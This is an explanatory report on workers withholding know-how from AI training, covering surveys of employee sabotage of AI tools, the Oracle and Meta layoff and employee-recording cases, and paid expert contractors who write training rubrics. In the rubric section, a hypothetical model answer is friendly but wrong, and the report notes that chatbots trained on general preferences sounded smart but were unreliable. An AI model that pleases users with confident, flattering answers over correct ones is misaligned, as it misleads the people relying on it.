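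The reasons people gave for their decisions were also mixed. On a scale of 1 to 7, those sharing with AI expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.1 against 3.1 for those sharing with people) and more control over how others would interpret their knowledge (4.7 against 3.9). Five of the 30 people sharing with AI raised the risk of replacement, as did one of the 31 sharing with people. One of them worried about losing a job "because you have trained AI to replace your functions". But in both groups the most common worry was that someone would apply the knowledge where it didn't fit. About half of those sharing with people mentioned helping others as a reason, compared with about a quarter of those sharing with AI.

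Song and colleagues then listed seven safeguards and asked which would make people more willing to contribute. On average, all seven did in both groups. Credit for later use mattered much more to the AI group (6.1 against 5.0), and so did the ability to correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution (6.0 against 5.3). Payment and a promise not to use the knowledge to replace anyone raised willingness by similar amounts in both groups. Only the difference on credit remained statistically significant after adjusting for the number of questions asked. Some participants wanted their name on the work, while others wanted to stay anonymous.

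An employer can delete a stored skill on request but cannot reliably remove what a trained model has learned. Participants in the study were not told whether the AI would look up what they shared or be trained on it, so some who agreed to share may have had the first in mind and would have refused the second.

### What workers admit to in surveys

Company surveys cover far more people than the experiments, but the firms that paid for them often have something to sell. Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada. Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) reports that 35% were guarding knowledge to protect their job security, and 38% were reluctant to train others in what they did best. Both questions were about colleagues, not teaching AI.

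AI probably explains only part of the 35%, despite that headline. About 20% of the same workers reported stress about AI replacing them, so many of those guarding their knowledge may have had other reasons. Knowledge hiding is also older than today's AI. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a 2012 study that already treated it as an established behaviour in organisations, along with newer research that links it to insecurity about AI. Nobody can tell how much knowledge hiding has grown without earlier answers to the same question, for example from 2019.

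*Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 29% of employees, and 44% of Gen Z employees, sabotage their company's AI strategy. The report is by WRITER, which sells AI agents to large companies. WRITER and the research agency Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees between December 2025 and January 2026. All the employees were non-technical staff who already used AI at work, so the sample excluded people who avoided it entirely.

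Much of what WRITER counts as sabotage has little to do with holding back. Its examples are putting company information into public AI tools, using tools the company hasn't approved, and refusing to use AI. An employee who pastes a client's contract into an unapproved chatbot because the official one is worse breaks a rule but is hardly resisting AI. WRITER also sells a platform that it says gives IT departments full control, so it benefits when executives see unapproved tools as sabotage.

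Some of this behaviour does keep knowledge from the employer. Ekelhart and colleagues expect that workers who feel the company's assistant weakens their position will move their methods into personal assistants that the company can't see. A survey that covers only which tools people use can't show whether they chose a personal assistant to protect their position or for convenience.

The more serious acts are rarer. *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*, from Workplace Insight, breaks down an earlier WRITER survey in which 31% admitted to something that could count as sabotage. Around one in ten had deliberately lowered the quality of their work, tampered with performance measures or refused to use AI. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the newer survey, 30% of those who admitted sabotage gave fear of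 losing their job to AI as their main motive, which is about 9% of all employees surveyed. The overall share admitting sabotage barely changed between the two surveys, which doesn't suggest that sabotage is growing.

Lichtenberg also describes a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers by the company Software Finder. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% said they held back for fear of becoming replaceable. About 13% had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. The experiments don't measure this kind of withholding, in which the system gets no corrections to learn from because the employee does the work herself. Resisters earned about 20% less than workers who embraced AI, but managers and other well-paid people are more likely to adopt it, so the gap doesn't show that resisting lowers pay.

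### From a survey answer to a real job

People may hold back more or less than they say they would, and the experiments give some evidence for each. In Cullen and colleagues' September draft, learning about AI training greatly reduced people's stated willingness to share what they knew with their employer, but only slightly reduced their willingness to hand over real survey data. Song and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with 23% of the AI group refusing to share with an imaginary employer and 40% refusing to share with a real library. Both comparisons differ in more than whether the choice was real. The first compares knowledge from a main job with survey answers. The second compares a company's private library with one open to outsiders, and people sharing with humans also refused the open library more often.

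Participants in both studies also risked little by refusing, since they gave up at most a small payment and no manager was watching. At work, refusing may put a person's job at risk sooner than cooperating would. In WRITER's survey, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said that people who refuse to become proficient won't be considered for promotion. Executives may exaggerate their plans, particularly to an AI company, but employees who hear such statements have good reason not to refuse openly.

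The experiments provide almost no evidence about quieter forms of withholding. Song and colleagues' participants finished the task and checked the extracted knowledge before they learned that anyone might reuse it, so they had no reason to leave things out. The design measures whether people will release knowledge they have already written down, but workers who know in advance that it might be reused may never write it down. Cullen and colleagues only asked participants to predict whether they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, and the answers were inconclusive.

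The experiments are therefore better evidence that workers hold back than of how large the effect is. Two teams, using different people and tasks, found that some workers share less when they know that AI will learn from them or use what they know. This does not mean that 41% of an employer's staff will refuse. Fewer would probably refuse a manager in person, and an unknown number would agree but do the work poorly.

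### An experiment inside a consulting firm

An experiment that began in July 2026 comes closer to real working conditions. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a large consulting firm that is inviting about 5,000 employees, in roughly 300 teams, to create AI coworkers, which are agents trained on an employee's own knowledge. The firm is running the experiment and will share the data with the researchers. The registry entry lists the trial as ongoing until July 2027 and contains the design but no results.

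Half of the employees can earn credit for the AI coworkers they build, in the form of recognition, better chances of promotion, and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The other half are not eligible and are not told that the credit exists. The firm assigns whole teams to one group or the other, which makes it less likely that someone without credit will learn about it from a colleague. The main question is whether employees in the credit group are more likely to sign up.

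A second random assignment, this time of individuals, compares cooperation with competition. Some employees learn that the firm may combine similar AI coworkers, in which case those with credit would share it in proportion to what each contributed. Others learn that the firm will keep the AI coworkers separate, so each employee's version will compete with those of colleagues. The survey also asks employees whether their decision would depend on how many similar colleagues build an AI coworker, to test the prediction that a worker has less reason to hold back once her coworkers have revealed what she knows.

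Credit is worth testing because it mattered so much to the AI group in Song and colleagues' study. But the firm is offering recognition, promotion and portable intellectual property as one package, so the experiment can't show which of them persuades people. The firm doesn't promise either group that it won't use the agents to replace their creators. If few people in either group sign up, the researchers will have to rely on employees' stated concerns to learn whether they feared for their jobs or were just busy.

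The researchers expect only 10% to 20% of the invited employees, or 500 to 1,000 people, to answer the survey. Those who most want to protect what they know may be the most likely to ignore it. A consultant could also sign up to please her manager and then teach her AI coworker as little as possible, and she would still count as willing under the main measure. The researchers hope to catch this by recording how much time and data people put into the training.

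## What workers report from inside companies

Workers at the software company Oracle and at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have described requests similar to those in the experiments, but with their salaries at stake instead of, at most, a small payment. Most of them spoke to journalists, many anonymously, and each saw only part of what the employer was doing. Both companies have confirmed some of what their staff reported, but neither has said whether the workers' own records helped build anything that replaced them.

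### Oracle

A technical writer whom TIME magazine calls Jill worked at Oracle across three decades and taught customers how to use its products. In 2025 Oracle asked her and others on her team to document some of their workflows so it could train its AI systems. On 31 March 2026 she was on her way to hospital for back surgery when her manager phoned to say Oracle had laid her off. She lost about $300,000 in unvested shares. She told TIME that companies have workers record what they do and then replace them with whatever they built.

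TIME interviewed eight former employees for its 1 May article. Another of them, who joined Oracle when it bought the health-records company Cerner, also said Oracle had told her to train AI on her work. She feared where this would lead, but after layoffs in September 2025, Oracle expected more from the remaining staff, and she was working 60 to 80 hours a week. "The AI is the only way we can get through our workload," she said. Holding back in training it might have left her with a worse tool and the same deadlines, a drawback the economists' models mostly leave out.

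Jill, by contrast, said that Oracle's internal chatbots produced "slop", saved no time and frustrated her team daily. This makes her conclusion harder to accept, because software that bad could not have done her job. If she is right about the chatbots, Oracle may have had better software that she never saw, laid her off for another reason, or decided that its customers would put up with worse manuals.

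Oracle declined to comment to TIME, and neither woman described what the company did with her material. Oracle could have trained a model on it, loaded it into a search tool or left it unused. Both women say Oracle asked for their knowledge to train AI, but there is no evidence of what, if anything, the AI learned from it.

Oracle's workforce fell from about 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to 31 May. In June, the company told investors that its adoption of AI had led, and might lead again, to "reductions to our workforce" (quoted in Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring*). It also listed management and product changes, performance issues, strategic shifts and acquisitions, but did not specify how many jobs it had cut for each reason (The American Bazaar, 2026).

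Shareholders can sue over a false statement in an annual report, so this admission carries more weight than an executive's remark at a conference. But Oracle also sells AI, which gives it some reason to credit AI with its own savings. The same report (Oracle, 2026) advertises a database that automates routine administration and is "engineered to lower labor costs". Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told a developers' conference that AI models now write Oracle's code, but gave no measurements. A laid-off software manager told TIME, also without measurements, that junior engineers were using AI to write faulty code, which senior engineers then had to fix.

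The main rival explanation for the layoffs is that Oracle needed money for data centres, and would have wanted fewer staff even if its AI were useless. According to *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026), on the technology news site TNW, the company's capital spending rose by 162% to $55.7 billion, almost all of it for data centres and cloud services. Oracle spent $23.7 billion more than its business brought in. In January, before the spring layoffs, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen had estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 employees could free $8 billion to $10 billion for data centres, between a third and two-fifths of that shortfall. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that severance and other exit costs came to $1.84 billion, up from $374 million the year before. At that cost, the cuts would pay for themselves quickly.

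Oracle's pattern of layoffs fits this explanation fairly well. TNW reported that the deepest cuts came at the former Cerner business, where TD Cowen estimated 8,000 to 10,000 layoffs, while the cloud and AI teams were largely spared and some grew. Programming is among the things AI does best, so if Oracle had simply cut the jobs AI could do, more of its cloud programmers should have lost theirs. Growing demand for cloud services may have protected them, though.

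Some former Oracle employees and the advocacy group What We Will surveyed 272 people whom the company had laid off. Of these, 62% were over 40, and 27% were due to receive shares within 90 days. Many believed that Oracle had chosen older, better-paid staff partly to avoid handing over the shares, which Oracle has not confirmed. The respondents may not be representative of everyone who was laid off. The survey also found that 22% had worked at Oracle for more than 15 years, but this is hard to interpret because Oracle reports tenure only for its remaining employees, 31% of whom have been there for ten years or more.

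### The Oracle severance campaign

Oracle offered laid-off workers four weeks' base pay plus one week for each year of service. In April, a group of them responded with the *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle*, which called for 16 weeks plus two for each year. Someone with twenty years at the company would get 56 weeks' pay instead of 24. The group also wanted six months of paid health insurance and the release of shares due within six months. They argued that Oracle had classified people as remote workers to avoid the 60 days' notice that American law requires in many mass layoffs. Colleagues on H-1B visas had 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country, so the group asked Oracle to keep them formally employed until at least June.

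None of the demands concerned AI. The group did not ask Oracle to pay for the workflows they had documented or to stop using them, although in the economic models this knowledge is the main thing a worker has to sell. They probably had stronger legal arguments about notice periods and shares. They were also asking a year too late, because Oracle needed Jill's help in 2025 but no longer needed it by April 2026.

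Oracle replied that it would deal with people only individually. Former employees told TIME that the company then rejected many individual requests, sometimes in standard wording unrelated to the person's circumstances. The group had little leverage beyond bad publicity, because its members no longer worked at Oracle and, according to the company, no union represents any of its roughly 49,000 employees in the United States. The size of the group is uncertain. TIME reported that more than 600 people had signed, while the organisers' own page lists more than 200 confirmed signers and more than 600 people "engaged in conversation".

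### Meta's recording programme

Meta's staff leaked memos and screenshots as events unfolded, so outsiders can follow this case almost week by week. On 21 April 2026 a research scientist announced the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI, to colleagues. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes software that would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites on US employees' computers, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted to improve its models at tasks they did poorly, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The scientist wrote that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

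A day earlier the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had told staff that he envisioned AI agents that would "primarily do the work" while people directed, reviewed and improved them. The agents would also learn from corrections, noticing where a person had felt the need to step in and doing better the next time. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the MCI recordings would be among the inputs.

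Employees asked whether they could opt out. "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," Bosworth replied, according to screenshots in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The software could monitor their Gmail activity, so he suggested that anyone with concerns avoid reading personal email at work. Meta did not run the programme in Europe because of privacy law and worker protections. The same week, it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled.

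Meta gave two accounts of what it wanted from the recordings. The spokesman talked about agents that would help people with everyday computer tasks. But eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* describes audio of a staff meeting, obtained by the pro-labour media group More Perfect Union. In it, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that AI "learns from watching really smart people do things". He thought Meta's engineers made better examples than outside contractors.

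Nearly anyone can demonstrate a dropdown menu, so an engineer who lets a company record her using one loses very little. But if Meta also wanted to learn how its engineers find faults in programs, it was collecting the skill it paid them for. The apps it recorded included the programming tool that most of them used, according to eWeek. Whatever the recordings contained, Zuckerberg's remark and Bosworth's memo make the employees' fear of replacement look reasonable.

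TNW (2026) reported that by May there were protest flyers and a petition, and that British colleagues had begun a union drive. TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* describes a small concession Meta made in early June, a button that paused the recording for up to 30 minutes, which would cover a visit to a bank's website or a visa application. By then the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, and the organisers kept calling for Meta to scrap the programme. One employee told the BBC that the button was "just an attempt at damage control". TNW also reported that the programme was collecting substantially more data about employees in the European Union than Meta had publicly acknowledged, even though Meta was not running it there.

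An internal data leak then had more effect than the petition. On 22 June a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone in the company could open databases full of MCI recordings, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Employees posted many complaints on internal forums, and Meta suspended the programme. It had found no sign that any employee had improperly looked at the data. Futurism reported that Bosworth admitted to staff that the programme had fallen short of its own privacy review. He later blamed a researcher who had put a processed version of the data in the wrong place, and insisted that no outsider had accessed it.

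In an interview covered in TNW's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth gave another reason for the programme's troubles. He said the recordings were too alike to give a model the variety it needs, because many examples of the same action are worth about as much as one. He said this was why, a couple of weeks after the launch, Meta had let people pause the software for as long as they liked. That is hard to reconcile with reports from June, some six weeks after the launch, that people could pause it for 30 minutes at a time. His explanation also makes a concession to protesters sound like a technical decision.

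But if he is right about the data, most of Meta's employees had little bargaining power, because one person's recordings could stand in for another's, as in Cullen and colleagues' model. Meta would miss only the recordings of people who do something unusual. The petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures, roughly 2% of a workforce of about 80,000. The share was higher among the people Meta recorded directly, because it installed the software only on computers in the United States, but it could still have trained its models without any of the signers. They could embarrass the company, which probably achieved more than withholding their mouse movements would have.

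The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained a model on them. Bosworth's remark about a researcher working with processed data suggests that someone had at least begun to prepare the recordings.

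Nobody disputes that Meta recorded its staff in order to train AI, but there is no public evidence that the training happened or that it produced an agent able to do anyone's job. The May layoffs had another cause. Reuters was already reporting Meta's plan to cut a tenth of its staff when it broke the news of the recordings, and the cuts began four weeks later, on 20 May. No company could turn a month of recordings into replacements for 8,000 people, so eWeek's joke that Meta learned by watching employees and then replaced them is wrong. Meta was also planning to spend up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which gave it much the same reason to save on salaries as Oracle had. AI tools that Meta already used may also have eliminated some jobs, since Zuckerberg had told investors that one very talented person could now finish projects that once took a big team.

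### King, and Oracle's staff in India

In July 2025, King, the Microsoft-owned studio behind the phone game Candy Crush, was cutting about 200 jobs. Anonymous employees told the trade site MobileGamer.biz that level designers had spent months building tools to make levels faster, and that those tools were now replacing the designers. They said the same had happened to the people who wrote the games' text.

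The workers' claim that the tools could do the work is plausible for levels. King had earlier trained software to play new levels and estimate how hard people would find them, so it could check a machine-made level automatically. Text is harder to check this way. It is less clear whether the tools caused the layoffs. Microsoft was cutting about 9,000 jobs company-wide that month, and the head of its games business told staff that it was ending some areas of work and removing layers of management. A studio that has to cut 200 jobs will probably cut them where it has tools to do the work. In that case, the level designers' tools influenced who was laid off but not how many, which depended on Microsoft's budget.

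Oracle's layoffs in India show that cheaper workers abroad can lose their jobs too. When Southern California Edison and Disney replaced their IT staff, much of the work went to contractors that employed Indian workers. At Oracle, about 12,000 of the roughly 30,000 people laid off were in India, according to ThePrint. (The 30,000 is larger than the 21,000 fall in Oracle's workforce because the latter is net of new hires.) One man there received an email asking him to sign his termination letter electronically if he wanted severance. By the afternoon he could no longer get into his laptop. The email to staff mentioned "certain organisational changes", which left it unclear whether AI was the reason. The scale of the cuts in India is evidence against the common suspicion that Oracle used AI as a cover for moving American jobs there.

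### How far testimony goes

Workers can report reliably on what they experience directly. Jill knows what Oracle asked her to write down, what purpose it gave and how well its chatbots worked. Company reports rarely mention any of this, and without the former Cerner employee's account, outsiders would not know that someone could fear a system and depend on it in the same week. But Jill did not see how Oracle chose whom to lay off, or what happened to her workflows after she handed them in.

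Being laid off also changes how people remember being asked to document their work. Companies have always asked staff to write down procedures, often for routine reasons such as covering holidays. After a layoff, the same request looks like preparation for it, and sometimes it was. Statements that workers made before they knew the outcome are therefore stronger evidence. Meta's employees warned that the recordings could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June, the recordings, including private conversations, turned out to be accessible to the whole company. The employees' fear that the recordings would be used to replace them may prove just as sound, but nothing has happened yet that would test it.

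The people who talk to journalists are not representative of those affected. TIME spoke to eight of as many as 30,000 affected workers. Workers who found a better job within two weeks have little reason to call a reporter, and those who need the severance may have to keep quiet to get it. The Oracle letter objected to the broad legal release and restrictive non-disclosure terms in the company's agreement, and reported that a substantial number of people had not signed it. Those who had not signed were freer to speak, and probably angrier than the rest. Selection can understate bad experiences as easily as exaggerate them, so nobody can use these interviews to estimate how many workers trained a replacement.

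Stories also seem more reliable as more outlets repeat them. TNW's article on Oracle's annual report mentions 47 database administrators in Austin whose work was reportedly handed to AI agents supervised by three senior architects. If true, this would be the best evidence in the Oracle case that the company's AI could do its employees' jobs. TNW attributes the account to a TIME report and says it could not confirm it from Oracle's disclosures. However, TIME's May article about the layoffs contains no such account. Much of the coverage of Meta also goes back to a few reports by Reuters, WIRED and Business Insider, so ten articles may rest on a single leaked memo. A genuine memo is still good evidence, because a manager wrote it before anyone was arguing about it.

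Two records would do much to settle what happened to Jill: one showing where her workflows went after she submitted them, and the document in which Oracle decided it no longer needed her post. If they exist, Oracle has them. The April letter put the company on notice to preserve everything relating to the layoffs.

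## Laid-off professionals hired to train AI

People who have lost a professional job can sell what they know to the companies that build AI models, working as expert contractors on projects that may last months or a couple of days. They rarely learn whose model they are training, but unlike the claims handler, they know their work trains AI.

### How the market works

In *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) attributed the demand for these workers to the lack of automatic quality tests for most jobs outside programming, such as financial analysis. AI developers have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like.

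A typical order starts when a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic finds that its model is weak at, say, chemistry. The developer goes to an intermediary, which recruits chemists, sets them tasks and has other contractors check the results. The intermediary delivers a batch of data and pauses the project while the developer sees whether the data helped. The developer may then order more, ask for something slightly different or stop.

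About half a dozen developers buy this data in bulk. The best-known intermediaries are Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake. Mercor started in 2023 as a service that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, and changed course when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Its chief executive announced a $20 billion valuation in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

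Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, found in August 2025 that listings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per listing had risen by 26%. The weak market hurt its users but also gave Handshake people to recruit for AI training. According to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), Handshake's annualised revenue was $550 million at the start of 2026 and had passed $1 billion by April.

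The intermediaries' workforce figures may overstate how many people are working at any given time. Foody wrote of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI, but Mercor told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week, which is fewer than one in 150. Most of the others have presumably signed up and are waiting for work. Scale AI's claim of more than 700,000 graduates may also include many people who are waiting.

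Mercor says it pays contractors $4 million a day. In November 2025 the figure was more than $1.5 million, according to *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Slashdot's summary of a Bloomberg report. Divided evenly among 30,000 people, $4 million a day is about $930 a week each. That would be a reasonable income if the work were steady, but it seldom is.

### How a lawyer's judgement becomes a score

In a hypothetical case, an intermediary asks a laid-off property lawyer to write a problem a client might bring, the best answer to it, and a list of criteria for marking other answers.

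She writes about a bakery with a ten-year lease. The lease lets the bakery leave after five years, on 1 September, if it gives six months' written notice and owes no rent on that day. In January the owner tells her lawyer that she wants to leave, and mentions in passing that she has been holding back some of the rent because the roof leaks.

The danger is in that last remark. If the landlord can show that the bakery owes rent on 1 September, it may be stuck with the shop for another five years. An experienced lawyer would tell the owner to pay the money under protest and claim for the roof separately. The contractor writes that advice as a letter, which the industry calls a "golden output", and then draws up her list, known as a rubric. Here it is with the marks for two answers from a model:

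| What the answer contains | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The need for written notice by 1 March | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The risk that unpaid rent cancels the right to leave | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Advice to pay under protest and claim for the roof separately | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Wording plain enough to send to the owner | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Assurance that she can safely go on holding back rent | −40 | −40 | 0 |
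| Total | | 0 | 80 |

Answer A is clear and friendly but wrong. A layman might well prefer it, and Dzieza reports that training on people's general preferences had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. The developer can instead train the model to score higher on the rubric, as the insurer could with the claims handler's criteria. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody compares the method to an English professor using criteria to grade essays.

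On some projects, the contractor also writes a "reasoning trace", which explains each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Other projects accept only problems that the model gets wrong. A current model would probably identify the unpaid rent, so the lawyer would have to spend time looking for a harder problem.

The largest exercises imitate whole workplaces. Mercor gives a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants their own email accounts and calendars and has them role-play a company, such as a mining firm deciding whether to build data centres. The team produces a hundred or more documents, which a second team uses to write problems for an AI model working inside the firm. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, a company that recreates business software so that AI agents can practise in it.

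Intermediaries can also sell the same kind of rubric as a test. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor's AI Productivity Index, or APEX, which grades models on tasks in medicine, consulting, investment banking and law using criteria that Mercor's contractors help write. Mercor now also offers employers tests based on their own workflows. An insurer could buy one to check whether a system can handle its claims, then buy data to improve it where it falls short. In the economic models, outside knowledge of this kind weakens the bargaining position of a firm's own staff.

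Most occupations still have few such tests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions, and 208 of 923 American occupations qualify. Only 924 of 18,797 tasks are covered at all. The map leaves out private tests and those that models have already mastered, so it understates how much material developers have. Mercor also has an interest in showing a large gap, since it sells the means of filling it.

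A rubric includes only what its author can put into words and thinks is worth marking. The lawyer in the example might have heard in the owner's voice that her real worry was money, but no line in the table covers that. Mary L. Gray, who co-wrote the book *Ghost Work*, doubts that this kind of training captures how people work. In *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026), she says that no technology researcher has been trained to study the social dynamics involved. Her doubt applies more to meeting clients than to drafting letters, so a firm that needs fewer people to draft letters may still hire fewer lawyers.

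### What the work pays

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a listings site, gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. The rate for the same profession varies enormously between platforms, as AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found when it compared each platform's median:

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
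|---|---|---|---|
| Law | IXO, $141 | RWS TrainAI Community, $20 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | Surge AI, $180 | Volga Partners, $18 | 17 |
| Medicine and nursing | Handshake AI, $180 | Invisible, $37 | 15 |
| Software and IT | IXO, $110 | Rise Data Labs, $30 | 18 |

Pay varies partly because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to Americans, the highest median for law, medicine and finance combined was $300 and the lowest was $24. A lawyer could earn a small fraction of what a colleague gets for similar work, depending on which advertisement they answer.

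Foody says Mercor can pay some poets $150 an hour because a poet teaches a model something once and the model then uses it with billions of users. That explains how much a developer can afford, but the actual rate depends on how many other people could do the job.

Lindsay (a pseudonym), an illustrator in her fifties whom Dzieza interviewed, was tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, along with about 5,000 others. Mercor had told them the project would run until the end of the year, but ended it in early November. It then invited them to a new project, which was the same job at $16 an hour. The tags were presumably as useful to Meta as before, but Mercor had found that thousands of people would do the work for 24% less.

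People also earn less than the advertised rates because some of their work is unpaid. Mercor's contractors install software called Insightful, which tracks their activity and can deduct time it classes as unproductive. Projects set a target time for each task. One man saw colleagues disappear from the project after they admitted going over the target, so he began switching the software off and finishing tasks for free. Another contractor's target fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If her task still took eight hours and she charged for only three and a half, an advertised rate of $60 an hour would become about $26.

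Some people do well, including a playwright Dzieza interviewed who was making $10,000 a month. But nearly every Mercor worker he interviewed reported that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on. Unhappy contractors have more reason to talk, so those interviews can't show how common this was across 30,000 people. The Meta project is better evidence because it affected thousands at once.

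### Why projects end without warning

Fortune reported that some contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects lasting weeks or months. Projects can also be much shorter. Katya, a former content marketer who was saving for a deposit on a flat, enjoyed her first project and thought it paid very well, but Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

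The way developers buy training data causes much of this. A project stops while the developer tests a batch, and resumes only if the results justify another order. If new instructions make each task take longer, the price the intermediary quoted the developer no longer covers its costs, so the intermediary cuts pay or rushes workers. A senior employee at one data company told Dzieza that buyers keep the intermediaries uninformed too.

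The intermediaries then pass all the risk to the contractors. They recruit far more people than they need because a spare contractor costs them nothing. Katya described colleagues rushing at new tasks "like piranhas" before the supply ran out. Mercor's spokeswoman replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That fairly describes the contract, but Mercor had told Lindsay's group how long their project would last.

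Projects also end when the model has learned enough. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics had steady work for about a year, writing three or four rubrics a week on problems that a model failed. By late 2025 he could barely write one a week, because the model found the right papers on every obscure theory or language he tried. The project closed, and months later he was still out of work. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech pathologist who trained models in Portuguese and creative writing, found that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week.

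These two come closer than most people in this market to having trained their own replacement, though the job they lost was the training job. Their evidence is limited to the kinds of question they were paid to ask. A linguist who can no longer write an exam question that the model gets wrong might still be better than the model at fieldwork.

### Files from past jobs

In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors for real work from past and current jobs. According to Storyboard18, the companies wanted the files themselves, including Word documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code, rather than summaries. Contractors also had to supply the original request behind each piece of work. The request and the finished work are valuable together because they show what a manager asked for and what a professional delivered, which an office agent has to learn.

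The files that contractors upload often don't belong to them, because in the United States an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their job. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal details before uploading. It also gave them a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*.

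A work file can still be confidential or belong to a former employer after the names are removed. If the property lawyer deletes the bakery's name from a real letter, her old firm still owns the letter, and a reader who knows the street might still recognise the client. In a consultant's spreadsheet, the secret may be the formula. The arrangement relies on contractors, who want the work and may have no lawyer, to decide correctly what is confidential. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) thought OpenAI was "putting itself at great risk". A former employer could also sue the contractor who handed over the file.

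Writing a rubric from memory is much safer than uploading an employer's files, because people may generally use the skills they gained in one job in the next. But the line between a contractor's skill and a former employer's method is hard to draw when the contractor remembers that method in detail. When contractors upload files from a current job, it is the employer, not the worker, who doesn't know that its knowledge is going into an AI model, and its other employees may bear the consequences.

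### Employees or contractors

By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months. Earlier suits had targeted Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale was settling. All the suits alleged that the companies wrongly treat their workers as independent contractors, who in the United States have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits.

The workers mainly argue that the companies exercise "extraordinary control". Freelancers ordinarily choose how to do a job and take the experience to other clients, but these contractors work against a timer and under monitoring software, and confidentiality agreements stop them from describing what they did. One suit, filed in December 2025, alleges that a man accepted a project without knowing what it was and then had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing access to work.

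California, where most of the cases are, presumes that workers in many occupations are employees unless the company can show, among other things, that their work falls outside its usual business. That would be hard for Mercor to show, because it sells training data and its contractors produce that data. Mercor has a better argument that people are contractors if they work a few evenings for several platforms and choose their own hours.

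The $16 rate was below the minimum wage in California and several other states. One supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in states where the minimum exceeded the project's rate, but that people already on the project could continue at $16. A legal win in one state might therefore change little. Glenn Danas, whose law firm is suing Mercor, pointed out that Uber needs drivers in the city where it operates, while a data company can recruit somewhere cheaper.

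### Contractors dismissed for using AI

The intermediaries forbid contractors to use AI because their product is human judgement and because models trained on too much AI-written text get worse. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) found that contractors on OpenAI projects lost their work for breaking this rule. One who admitted it showed Cox a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of his sources, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

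Reviewers who check for AI use are not allowed to run detection software, which one internal document calls unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The document tells them not to explain their suspicions, in case people learn to hide their AI use. An honest contractor who writes quickly and often uses dashes could therefore lose her income without learning why.

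Tight deadlines encourage the cheating. The woman whose target fell to three and a half hours used chatbots to help invent a problem that a chatbot couldn't solve, then asked another to make it sound more human. Every contractor who does this without getting caught weakens the intermediary's claim to be selling expertise. Undetected cheating may also mean that a model can do part of the expert's job of training AI.

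### How many lost their jobs to AI

Nobody has measured how many of the expert contractors who train AI had lost earlier work to it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes them as a mixture of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job and new graduates with advanced degrees. Amanda Brown, an assistant professor of biology in Texas, earned extra income by training models for Mercor and Handshake.

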